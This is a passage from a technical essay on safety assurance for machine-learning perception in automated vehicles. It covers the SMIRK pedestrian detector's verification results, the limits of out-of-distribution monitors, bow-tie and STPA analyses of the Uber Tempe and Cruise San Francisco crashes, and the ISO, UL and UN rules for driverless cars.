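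AMLAS lets engineers trace a test result back to a hazard. For example, the limit on false detections exists because of ghost braking. The method does not determine what the limit should be, and Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise safety metrics as an open question.

In their own example, a stop-sign detector must find the sign in 95% of images within 80 metres and report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of images. They translate these requirements, together with one on position, into a single score of at least 0.90. Two detectors could reach that score with different mixtures of missed and false signs, so engineers have to show that a detector that reaches the score also meets each requirement. SMIRK's requirements avoid this problem by limiting each kind of error separately.

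For stage 3, Borg and colleagues used each of eight human figures in the same 616 scripted scenarios. They also had five geometric shapes cross the road in 20 scenarios each, as examples of objects for which SMIRK should not brake. They then divided the images by figure and shape, so that the test data contained none of the human figures in the training data.

| Dataset | People | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
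| Development | Man in casual clothes; man in business clothes; woman in business casual clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes; man in business casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes; boy; male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

This division makes the verification test much more informative than a random split, which would have put nearly identical images in both training and test data. It also shows a weakness in how Borg and colleagues checked the balance of the data. They compared the whole dataset with Swedish accident statistics and found its mix of 50% men, 37.5% women and 12.5% children reasonable, but the development data contains no children and has twice as many men as women.

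Engineers from one company led the model's development, and engineers from another led its verification, as stage 5 requires. Stage 6 has since changed, and Paterson and colleagues now ask for a plan to monitor the component throughout its life and to handle any assumption that stops being true. SMIRK has never been in service, so it provides no evidence of how well such a plan works.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for focusing on development and relying on manual work with few software tools. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends AMLAS to systems that learn by trial and reward.

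### What the tests found

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements on the verification data. The table gives the results with and without the monitor.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
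| Runs of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The remaining two performance requirements were easy to meet. The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, against a limit of 50, and the slowest image took about 52 milliseconds to process, against a limit of 100.

The limit on runs of misses is inconsistent. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but Borg and colleagues judge the result against 3%. SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. The detector alone meets both, so the monitor causes the failure.

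The detector alone fails the requirement on false detections. The average of 0.21% understates the problem, because only about 1,000 of the 208,884 verification images show a cube or a pyramid, and nearly all the others show a real pedestrian. The published counts imply that the detector mistook the shape for a pedestrian in 456 of the cube and pyramid images, or 46%. In the internal test, it made the same mistake in 69% of the images with a sphere or a cone.

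Results by subgroup show a different problem. The next table gives misses as a share of the images that contain a pedestrian, at all distances unless noted.

| Subgroup | Missed by detector alone | Missed with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Pedestrians within 50 m | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| Running | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Walking | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Woman in business clothes | 0.1% | 0.1% |
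| Boy | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Construction worker | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| At the edge of the image | 16% | 22% |

Borg and colleagues identify children as the most difficult group to detect. Most of SMIRK's failures to detect the boy in the images occurred when he was more than 80 metres away, where he filled only a few pixels and the requirements did not apply. Within 80 metres, SMIRK missed him in only 0.6% of images.

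People at the edge of the image are a more serious weakness, since someone stepping into the road often enters the picture from the side. The detector missed the person in 165 of these images, the same number as its total misses within 50 metres. Almost all its close-range misses therefore probably involved people only partly in view.

The construction worker is the most revealing case. The detector found him almost every time, but the monitor rejected many of those correct detections.

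### The monitor as a barrier

In tests for ghost braking, the monitor rejected every sphere, cone, cube and pyramid that the detector had mistaken for a person. These are simple objects, so the result does not establish how the monitor would treat a dog, a road sign or a plastic bag.

It cannot prevent a missed pedestrian, because it examines an image only after the detector has found someone. It can only add misses. Within 50 metres, the detector found 99.8% of pedestrians and the monitor accepted 96.8% of those correct detections:

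0.998 × 0.968 = 0.966

The monitor discarded 2,762 correct detections in the verification data. All were within 50 metres, and 2,546 (92%) were of the construction worker. The published counts imply that SMIRK missed him in 8% to 9% of the images within 50 metres, which is above the 7% limit that the system met only on average. One robustness requirement also calls for SMIRK to identify pedestrians regardless of their appearance, so the claim that it met every requirement is doubtful.

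This did not show up in the internal test, where the monitor discarded only 21 correct detections, probably because the two people in that test were dressed much like those in the training data.

Once the monitor has rejected an object, even wrongly, SMIRK ignores it from then on, whatever later images show. The first check takes place when a collision is 4 seconds away. If the car and the pedestrian approach each other at less than 45 km/h, they are then less than 50 metres apart, the range in which all the wrong rejections occurred. At higher speeds they are usually farther apart at the first check, unless the pedestrian steps out late.

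### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

The construction worker example shows why an out-of-distribution monitor is an imperfect barrier. Safety depends on whether the system's output is wrong, and the monitor only measures whether the input is unusual.

| | Detector is right | Detector is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Finds a man in a business suit | Misses a person partly outside the image |
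| Unusual input | Finds the construction worker | Takes a pyramid for a pedestrian |

A monitor for wrong outputs should raise an alarm for both cases in the right-hand column. An out-of-distribution monitor responds to the cases in the bottom row, so it rejects the worker along with the pyramid. It would not be expected to respond to the first miss, even if SMIRK ran it on every image.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) makes a similar distinction using a rare traffic sign. A model may fail to recognise the sign because the training data contains too few examples of it, or because developers chose the training settings that gave the best average score and the model never learned that sign. More data may help in the first case, but the second is an error inside the domain the data was supposed to cover.

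Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested whether three standard out-of-distribution methods could detect when a person detector had missed someone in everyday photographs. Given one photograph with a miss and one without, the methods ranked the photograph with the miss as more suspicious only 52.5% to 54.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A monitor they trained on examples of the detector's failures achieved 92.9%.

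Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the new monitor because the standard methods had learned only from images without misses. The standard methods also did better on images far from the training data, such as sketches and paintings, where the best of them averaged 68.9%. Measuring how unusual an input is therefore helps to detect failures on very unusual inputs, but works poorly for ordinary scenes.

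The detector found 66.1% of the people in the photographs of rain, snow and fog, which are the closest to road conditions. When the new monitor screened out doubtful images, the detector found 71.4% of the people in the remaining images, compared with at most 68.3% for the standard methods. On actual road scenes, the TRIM monitor could catch nearly all misses only by raising many false alarms. Neither result would justify assigning such a monitor a high integrity in a bow tie.

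How the car responds to an alarm matters as much as how accurate the alarm is. SMIRK responds by cancelling braking, which is reasonable if the object is a pyramid but dangerous if it is a person. A monitor that predicts missed pedestrians would call for the opposite response, such as slowing down. SMIRK might reduce the harm from wrong rejections by warning the driver or braking gently, but engineers would then have to assess whether those responses could cause ghost braking.

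### From the simulator to the road

Borg and colleagues also tested the complete system in 25 driving scenarios with pedestrians. SMIRK signalled the brakes at the first opportunity in all of them, but two ended in a collision. In one, a car travelling at 11 metres per second slowed to 3 before hitting a pedestrian who had been 15 metres away. In the other, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car hit them at almost full speed. Full braking would have slowed the car noticeably in the second or so before impact, so the simulated brakes may have responded late. Both runs still passed because the requirement was only that SMIRK begin to brake.

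SMIRK never braked for a shape in 13 further scenarios, or when Borg and colleagues repeated them once with small random changes. Even if all 26 runs were independent, they would only support a claim that ghost braking occurs in fewer than about 11% of such encounters.

The verification set is large but lacks variety. All 208,884 images come from 1,888 scripted scenarios with three people and two shapes, and the results for children describe one simulated boy. Objects appear in the simulator only if someone adds them to a script, and Borg and colleagues recognise that this particularly limits the non-pedestrian examples. On a real road, shadows, posters, animals and roadside objects would give the detector many more chances to make a false detection.

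The simulated radar is also simple: every person has the same radar signature, and every shape has the signature of a sphere. Borg and colleagues accept that more realistic signatures might have changed the results. In earlier work, they found that very similar scenarios could produce considerably different results in two simulators. The tests therefore support a claim about SMIRK in one simulator. To extend that claim to a road, engineers would need to collect recordings from real cameras and radars and compare the system's errors on the road with its errors in simulation.

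The safety case also covers only the learned component. RISE assumes that the rest of the development meets ISO 26262.

Later researchers have used SMIRK mainly as a starting point. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) cites it in work on models combining vision, language and driving actions. In *PCICF*, Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) found that SMIRK's data did not represent city crossings well enough because each scene contains at most one pedestrian. They created MoreSMIRK, which has 104 crossing patterns with up to three people on each side, and used these patterns to classify crossings in real videos from Canada. This could help engineers find situations their tests do not cover. But the method starts with the output of a standard person detector, so it may miss the same people as the system under test.

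*Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports results from real roads for a different learned braking model, which the Chinese carmaker Li Auto has installed in hundreds of thousands of vehicles. Over a billion kilometres, the model produced more than 100 correct activations for every false one. Cars with the model also drove 35% further without an accident than those with the company's earlier rule-based system.

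Unlike SMIRK's detector, the model receives the positions and movements of objects that other software has already tracked, and decides whether to brake. If that software misses a pedestrian, the model receives no data about that person.

Wang and colleagues had to balance missed braking against false braking during training. The people labelling the data had different tolerances for risk, so they disagreed about when the car should brake. Most of the labelled examples were also dangerous events, whereas ordinary driving is mostly safe, and this mismatch could cause false alarms. An automatic labelling system let them use a billion unlabelled examples. Accepting only its most certain labels would have excluded much of the useful data, so they instead checked its labels against the physics of how the objects moved.

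The ratio of 100 to 1 is strong evidence against frequent ghost braking, but it leaves out the pedestrians the car did not brake for. A system that braked only in the most obvious emergencies could achieve an even better ratio. The accident figure is more useful for judging missed braking, because a failure to brake can end in an accident. For a safety case, engineers would also need the number of dangerous encounters and the share in which the car braked in time, broken down by light, weather and type of pedestrian.

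## Two robotaxi crashes read barrier by barrier

SMIRK's developers weighed missed pedestrians against ghost braking in a simulator. Uber's self-driving division faced the same trade-off on public roads and delayed its cars' emergency braking to avoid ghost braking. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of its test cars hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a main road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) also covers the company's decisions in the preceding months.

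### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Street lamps lit the dry road, and there was no crosswalk where the woman was crossing. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted movement |
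|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
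| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where the pedestrian had been and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough to give her a history again, the software predicted that she would move as that type of object normally does, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane means along the lane. As a result, although the sensors tracked her until the crash, the software did not predict that she would walk into the car's lane until 1.2 seconds before impact.

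Uber's system never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assumed that she meant to cross the road, because she was not at a crosswalk. It could have predicted that she would cross only by tracking her consistently. Uber could have foreseen this gap, because its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, their operators regularly met people crossing between junctions, and the company trained them for it.

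### Brakes that waited for the operator

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. Uber had designed the software to respond to an emergency with a one-second pause, called action suppression, during which the car did not brake. The software used the pause to check that the danger was real, and the operator was expected to take control, but no alarm sounded when the pause began. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision completely. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and begin to slow gradually. In Tempe the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

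Removing the pause would have achieved little by itself. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second (43 mph) and had about 22 metres left. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared in each second. If the car had started braking at once within that limit, and the brakes had no lag, it would have reached her after 1.23 seconds at a speed of:

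19.3 − ½ × 5 × 1.23² = 15.5 metres per second, or 35 mph

After the crash, Uber raised the limit to 20. With that change and the same maximum braking force, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

The Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking might have done better, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, though, and the real car was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the top speed for which the pedestrian function was designed. However, when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, recreated the crash on a test track with the same model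 at the same speed, the car either avoided the dummy or hit it much more slowly.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking in time.

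### The Tempe bow tie

As in the earlier street example, the top event is the car approaching an obstruction at an unsafe speed. The threat is a pedestrian crossing between junctions, and the consequence is a fatal collision.

| Side | Barrier | State | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Path prediction | Defeated | The software kept reclassifying her and discarding her history |
| Prevention | Operator's lookout | Defeated | She was watching her phone |
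| Prevention | Second operator | Absent | Uber had switched to one operator per car about five months earlier |
| Recovery | Volvo's warning and braking | Absent | Both were off while Uber's system was driving |
| Recovery | Uber's automatic braking | Dependent on the operator | It paused for her to act, and would not brake hard just to soften an impact |
| Recovery | Alarm | Dependent on the operator | It could help only if she reacted, and it came too late |

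Once path prediction had failed, every barrier still in the car depended on one person's attention. The second operator would have been a limited safeguard, because that person's main job was to record events on a laptop. The NTSB still regards removing the second operator as a loss of redundancy, since another person could spot a danger or remind the driver to watch the road.

The operator's attention also depended on how well the software drove. People monitor automation less carefully when it rarely fails, which is called automation complacency. Improving the driving software can weaken the human barrier behind it. Similarly, a reliable braking alert might make pilots look out less carefully.

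Uber could check on its operators through a driver-facing camera in each car, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's. The company knew that this barrier could fail, because it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car and a device that chimed when the driver looked away. The updated software kept an object's history after reclassifying it and allowed for people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber also removed the braking pause, let the car brake hard to soften an impact, and changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's system could stay on. In Uber's simulation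 of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

### A collision, a stop and a pullover in San Francisco

In the Tempe crash, barriers were missing or did not act in time, whereas in the San Francisco crash five years later, a safety measure injured someone when it acted.

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, pulled away from a traffic light next to a human-driven Nissan. A woman was crossing the road ahead against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The robotaxi braked too late, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath, reaching 7.7 mph.

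Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes and published its analysis with many passages blacked out (Cruise, 2024). Stanford's Center for Internet and Society describes Exponent as known for working with defendants (Stanford CIS, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) draws on the same material but is more critical of the robotaxi's design.

Koopman first criticizes how the robotaxi drove before it hit the woman. While she was crossing its lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its machine-learning software predicted that she would be gone when the car arrived. That prediction was correct, but the higher speed left less time to react to anything unexpected. The software also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. It checked those paths only for conflicts with the robotaxi's route,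 so it did not treat a likely collision in the next lane as a danger.

The published speeds suggest that the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her, although Exponent concludes that it might have hit her anyway. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. At that point the robotaxi was travelling at 17.6 mph and was roughly 23 metres from where it hit her. Moderate braking, at half the acceleration of gravity, would stop a car from that speed in about 6 metres, so the robotaxi could have stopped well short of her even after a one-second delay. Exponent's view that a human driver would probably have hit her too is more convincing, because people typically need 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

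### Why the robotaxi moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or pulled it over, depending partly on which side of the car had been hit. It determined this from where it had been tracking objects just before the impact. But the woman was lying so close to the front of the car that the lidar sensors could detect little more than her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, which triggered a move to the outermost lane instead of the emergency stop that would have followed a frontal collision.

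The robotaxi was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrongly labelled, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. Although Cruise treats the map error as a lesser cause, on Exponent's account the car would not have moved without both errors, so a fault tree would join them with an AND gate. If the car had recognised a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop, and if the map had been right, it would already have been in an acceptable place to stop.

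The software got the woman's location wrong, but failure to recognise her as a pedestrian did not contribute to this decision. After a collision, it treated every object that was not a vehicle or something similarly large as a possible person, which was an appropriately cautious rule.

Pulling over created the danger in this crash, though it makes sense after many others. A car that stops in traffic may be hit from behind or block an ambulance, and San Francisco had already criticised Cruise for stranded cars that obstructed roads. The industry calls the intended result a minimal risk condition, which only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. As Koopman points out, it does not guarantee that the risk is as low as possible.

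A second bow tie can represent that danger. The pullover is the threat, and the top event is the car moving with a person underneath it.

| Side | Barrier | State | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Identifying the point of impact | Defeated | The software recorded a side collision |
| Prevention | Recognising that the car was already in the outermost lane | Defeated | The map was wrong |
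| Prevention | Check by a remote assistant | Absent | The car moved after about a twentieth of a second |
| Recovery | Detecting the person underneath | Defeated | A camera showed her legs, but the software did not track them |
| Recovery | Stopping when the wheels behave abnormally | Partly effective | The car stopped after about 20 feet |

Remote staff connected within about five seconds and could see and hear what was happening, but the car was already pulling over. It stopped because the trapped woman's body resisted its movement, making one wheel spin and the wheel-speed readings diverge. The software responded to a loss of control over the car's motion and did not detect that she was trapped. Without that response, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

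### The recall

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise filed a recall on 7 November covering the software in 950 vehicles, according to *ODI Resume* (2025), an investigation summary by the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. The company said the updated software would have kept the robotaxi where it was after it hit the woman.

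The recall addressed only the car's behaviour after a collision, so it did not require a change to the software that had accelerated the car towards a person in a crosswalk. NHTSA had opened its investigation over the broader question of whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. The agency closed the case in January 2025, after Cruise had ceased operations.

Cruise also created the post of chief safety officer and paused its driving operations nationwide. Its chief executive and several other senior managers left.

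### The objection to event chains

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, focuses on commands instead of failures. The analyst first draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. For a robotaxi, the controllers include the driving software and the remote staff. The analyst then considers four ways each command could be unsafe. The examples below were easy to write because the crashes had already happened.

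| How a command can be unsafe | Pulling over after a collision | Emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The car stays in traffic and another vehicle hits it | The car does not brake hard because a collision is unavoidable |
| Given when it causes harm | The car pulls over with a person underneath | The car brakes for a false detection, and a following car hits it |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car moves before a remote assistant has looked | The car waits one second after recognising an emergency |
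| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The car keeps going although something is resisting its wheels | The car releases the brakes while a person is still in front |

Finally, the analyst asks why a controller might give each unsafe command. The controller may represent its surroundings incorrectly, as Cruise's software did, or lack feedback, as Uber's operator did when the braking pause began without an alarm.

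Leveson objects first to the structure of bow ties and fault trees, which represent an accident as a chain in which one event leads to the next unless a barrier stops it. That is a fair description of both methods, even though several chains can meet at one event.

The next premise is that this structure leads engineers to equate safety with reliable barriers. The arithmetic does encourage this, because in a bow tie that contains the pullover only as a recovery barrier, raising its integrity from 0.95 to 0.99 always reduces the calculated risk. On the road, the same improvement could make the car pull over more reliably when someone is trapped underneath.

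STPA's supporters argue that accidents can happen without any component failing. This is true of the San Francisco crash if failures are limited to broken parts and programming errors, since Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed. Koopman points instead to functional insufficiencies, which are weaknesses in a system working as built and are covered by ISO 21448. But the argument does not hold for every kind of failure that a bow tie can include, because the software misjudged the impact and the map was wrong, and both are barrier failures in a bow tie.

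A further premise is that some causes affect many parts of an accident at once and do not fit anywhere in a chain. Before the Tempe crash, for example, Uber removed the second operator, rarely checked its camera recordings and disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking. The NTSB traces such weaknesses to a poor safety culture. Engineers can attach each decision to a barrier in a bow tie, but the diagram would not show that one organisation was weakening several barriers over the same period. In STPA, the company's managers appear as controllers, so their decisions and the feedback they ignored are part of the analysis.

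The two crashes are evidence that an important class of accidents is easy to overlook, but not that a bow tie cannot represent such accidents. Critics go further and conclude from the premises above that engineers who rely on event chains will overlook them.

### Recovery actions as threats

Defenders of bow ties can reply that engineers should enter each recovery action as a threat in another bow tie, as the table does for the pullover. NASA's AdvoCATE software already lets engineers use an existing barrier as the source of a new hazard, so the method can represent harmful safety measures.

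A bow tie that includes both dangers also lets engineers compare a measure's benefit with its harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that after 1,000 collisions in which the robotaxi could pull over, another vehicle would hit it 20 times if it stayed in its lane, and a person would be trapped underneath twice. Pulling over immediately would prevent the 20 crashes but drag two people. If waiting briefly for a remote check exposed the car to a tenth of the danger from traffic, the wait would lead to two crashes, and nobody would be dragged as long as the check worked. A bow tie that includes only the danger from traffic would show the 20 prevented crashes but not the two people dragged.

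The additional bow ties could create a loop, because the pullover might cause another collision, after which the car might try to pull over again. The graph behind a safety architecture cannot contain loops, so engineers would have to enter each later collision as a separate event and limit how many rounds they analyse.

A more serious weakness, as with the drones, is that someone has to think of a harmful case before it can enter the model. STPA requires analysts to consider when each command would cause harm. They can still answer poorly, but they are less likely to skip the question.

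### What each method could have found beforehand

A competent bow-tie analysis would probably have been enough for Tempe. People crossing between junctions were an obvious threat, since Uber trained its operators to deal with them. Listing the barriers would have shown that Volvo's automatic braking was off and that Uber's relied on the operator. If engineers had listed the operator under the same name before and after the top event, an automatic check would also have flagged the repetition. STPA might have drawn more attention to the missing alarm and the one-second delay.

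Neither method would have helped unless Uber had acted on the results, and the choice between them mattered less than the gaps in the company's safety management. At the time of the crash, its self-driving division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager responsible only for the risks of road testing.

STPA has a clearer advantage in the San Francisco crash. An engineer drawing a single bow tie would naturally list the pullover as a recovery barrier and not examine it further. An engineer using STPA would have had to consider when pulling over could cause harm, and a person trapped under the car is a fairly obvious case when the car might just have hit a pedestrian. A rule that the car must not move until it or a remote assistant has located everyone nearby would have covered the Nissan, the raised leg and the map error without the engineer having to foresee any of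 them. Koopman recommends much the same rule.

This advantage looks larger in hindsight than it was. Cruise's software already made an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a possible pedestrian, so its designers had recognised that a car should stay put after some collisions. Another entry warning that the car must not drag people might have seemed redundant. STPA's final step would have been more useful because it required the designers to ask how the software could mistake a frontal impact for a side impact. Bow-tie analysts could have reached the same question by assessing the integrity of the impact detector when a person is lying low in front of the car.

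Engineers might also have found the scenario and dismissed it. Koopman reports that Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact an "insane hypothetical". STPA does not produce probabilities, so the scenario could have been one of hundreds on a list, and engineers might have turned first to stranded cars, which were causing complaints every week. The investigators Cruise hired did not examine its safety engineering practices, so their findings do not establish whether anyone at Cruise had considered a trapped pedestrian before the crash.

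## Road-vehicle standards and Waymo's driverless service

ISO 26262 is one of five main documents that a developer of driverless cars now has to consider. It covers faults, so it would have added little to an account of the Uber and Cruise crashes, neither of which began with a broken part.

### One missed pedestrian under five standards

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road with the low sun behind her. Glare turns most of the camera image white, and the neural network does not detect her.

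Under ISO 26262, engineers look for malfunctions that could cause this, such as the camera's exposure control sticking at its night setting. The classes for severity, exposure and controllability then determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which grades how strict development must be, from A to D. Engineers commonly add up the class numbers as a shorthand. The worst classes, S3, E4 and C3, total 10 and give level D, and each point below 10 lowers the level by one. If an attentive driver could usually brake in time, controllability might be C2, which would give level C. With nobody at the wheel, controllability is C3, so the same camera fault requires stricter measures in a robotaxi.

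ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a camera works as specified but the sun is too bright for it. Engineers record the weakness, here the camera's limited contrast range, and the condition that exposes it. They can then add a lidar, which measures distances with its own laser light, or make the car slow down when it drives towards a low sun. They also sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them. Glare becomes a known hazard once a test drive reveals it, but engineers still have to argue that few unknown hazards remain.

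ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse. In a car that still needs a driver, the driver may start reading messages because the system usually works, and then not brake when glare makes it fail. Passengers can misuse a driverless taxi too. In *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, Baron mentions a lawsuit by a cyclist who says a Waymo passenger opened a door into her path.

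ISO/PAS 8800 addresses the causes of the network's failures in glare. The training data may contain too few backlit pedestrians, or annotators may have left people unlabelled because they could not see them in the washed-out image. Developers can require a minimum number of images of backlit pedestrians and set a separate pass mark for them, so a good average does not hide poor results on them. AMLAS, the method behind SMIRK's safety case, addresses similar problems.

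ISO/TS 5083 covers the automated driving system as a whole. Engineers applying it have to decide, for instance, whether the car should brake when the lidar detects an obstacle and the camera does not, and how it should drive if glare blinds the camera for ten seconds. UL 4600 is a standard for the safety case. It lists many topics that the case has to address but sets no pass marks for the car's driving. For glare, for example, the developer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable and support the argument with evidence that an independent assessor can examine.

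| Standard | Edition | Entry for the missed pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Exposure control sticks; self-test and second camera |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Working camera cannot cope with low sun; lidar and lower speed |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | Too few backlit people in the data; data requirement and separate test |
| ISO/TS 5083 | First, 2025 | Sensors disagree; rule for braking, tested on the whole car |
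| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | Argument and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable |

ISO has been revising ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, so newer editions may have appeared by December 2026. All five documents are voluntary unless a regulator or contract makes them binding. ISO/PAS 8800 is also provisional because it is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO must turn into a full standard or withdraw within six years.

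Abbaspour and colleagues welcome ISO/PAS 8800 but warn that it complicates an already complex field. Several entries in the table concern the same barrier, the car's ability to detect a person in front of it, and different teams may write them. For example, the ISO 21448 team might count the lidar as a separate safeguard against glare, while the ISO 26262 team knows that the lidar and the camera share a computer. NASA's drone engineers solved this kind of problem by storing each barrier once in a shared model. None of the five standards provides such a model, so the developer has to build it.

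### The United Nations regulation

Governments have agreed on common rules for automated driving, but those rules were not yet in force in early December 2026. A UN forum in Geneva adopted them on 24 June in two votes, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. One vote was under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The other was under a 1998 agreement whose members, including the United States, China and Canada, each decide whether to turn the text into national law.

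The version under the 1958 agreement is UN Regulation No. 185. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member states six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 members, meaning at least 13, object. That is unlikely because everyone who voted in June was in favour.

The regulation covers cars that can do all of the driving in stated conditions. A manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, describes the evidence:

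- a safety management system that covers the car's whole life, with internal and external audits
- a description of the operational design domain, including roads, weather, light and other traffic
- a safety case that identifies the hazards, explains the measures against them and argues that no unreasonable risk remains
- results from simulation, test tracks and public roads, with reasons to trust the simulation
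- monitoring in service, with reports to the authorities and recorded driving data

For the pedestrian in glare, the manufacturer would have to state whether the domain includes low sun, explain what protects her, and show that its simulator reproduces glare realistically, but it would not have to meet a set detection rate. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafters chose to rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. This suits a technology whose dangerous inputs nobody can list in advance, but it relies heavily on the judgement of the authority that reads the safety case.

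The comparison with a human driver is open to interpretation. GlobalAutoRegs lists a proposal for the official guidance that would have manufacturers explain how they define a competent and careful driver, with no approach presumed better than another. An average of all drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a system could beat that average and still be worse than an attentive driver.

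In October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Japan proposed a review of how the rules apply to end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from interpreting the images to deciding how to drive. In such a system, engineers may not be able to observe separately whether the car detected a pedestrian. They might see only that it did not brake, which would make it hard to assign the failure to a barrier or to one of the causes in the table.

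The United States has no unified federal system for certifying driverless cars. According to *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026), manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards that do not explicitly cover driverless systems, and the states decide who may operate driverless cars on public roads. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and may add chapters on safety cases and on driving through roadworks. It will take comments until July 2027.

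### What Waymo publishes about its safety case

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs the largest driverless service in the United States. Waymo says on its safety data page that it evaluates every new combination of hardware and software in three layers: vehicle architecture, driving behaviour, and operations. In the glare example, a blinded camera belongs to the architecture layer, driving too fast towards a low sun to the behaviour layer, and a remote worker misreading the washed-out image to the operations layer.

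Waymo sets acceptance criteria for the hazards in these layers and combines the results in a safety case. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) summarises the approach as layered, credible and dynamic. "Credible" refers to a separate assessment of whether the argument and its evidence deserve trust. "Dynamic" means that the company predicts how safe a release will be, then checks and refines that prediction with experience on the road.

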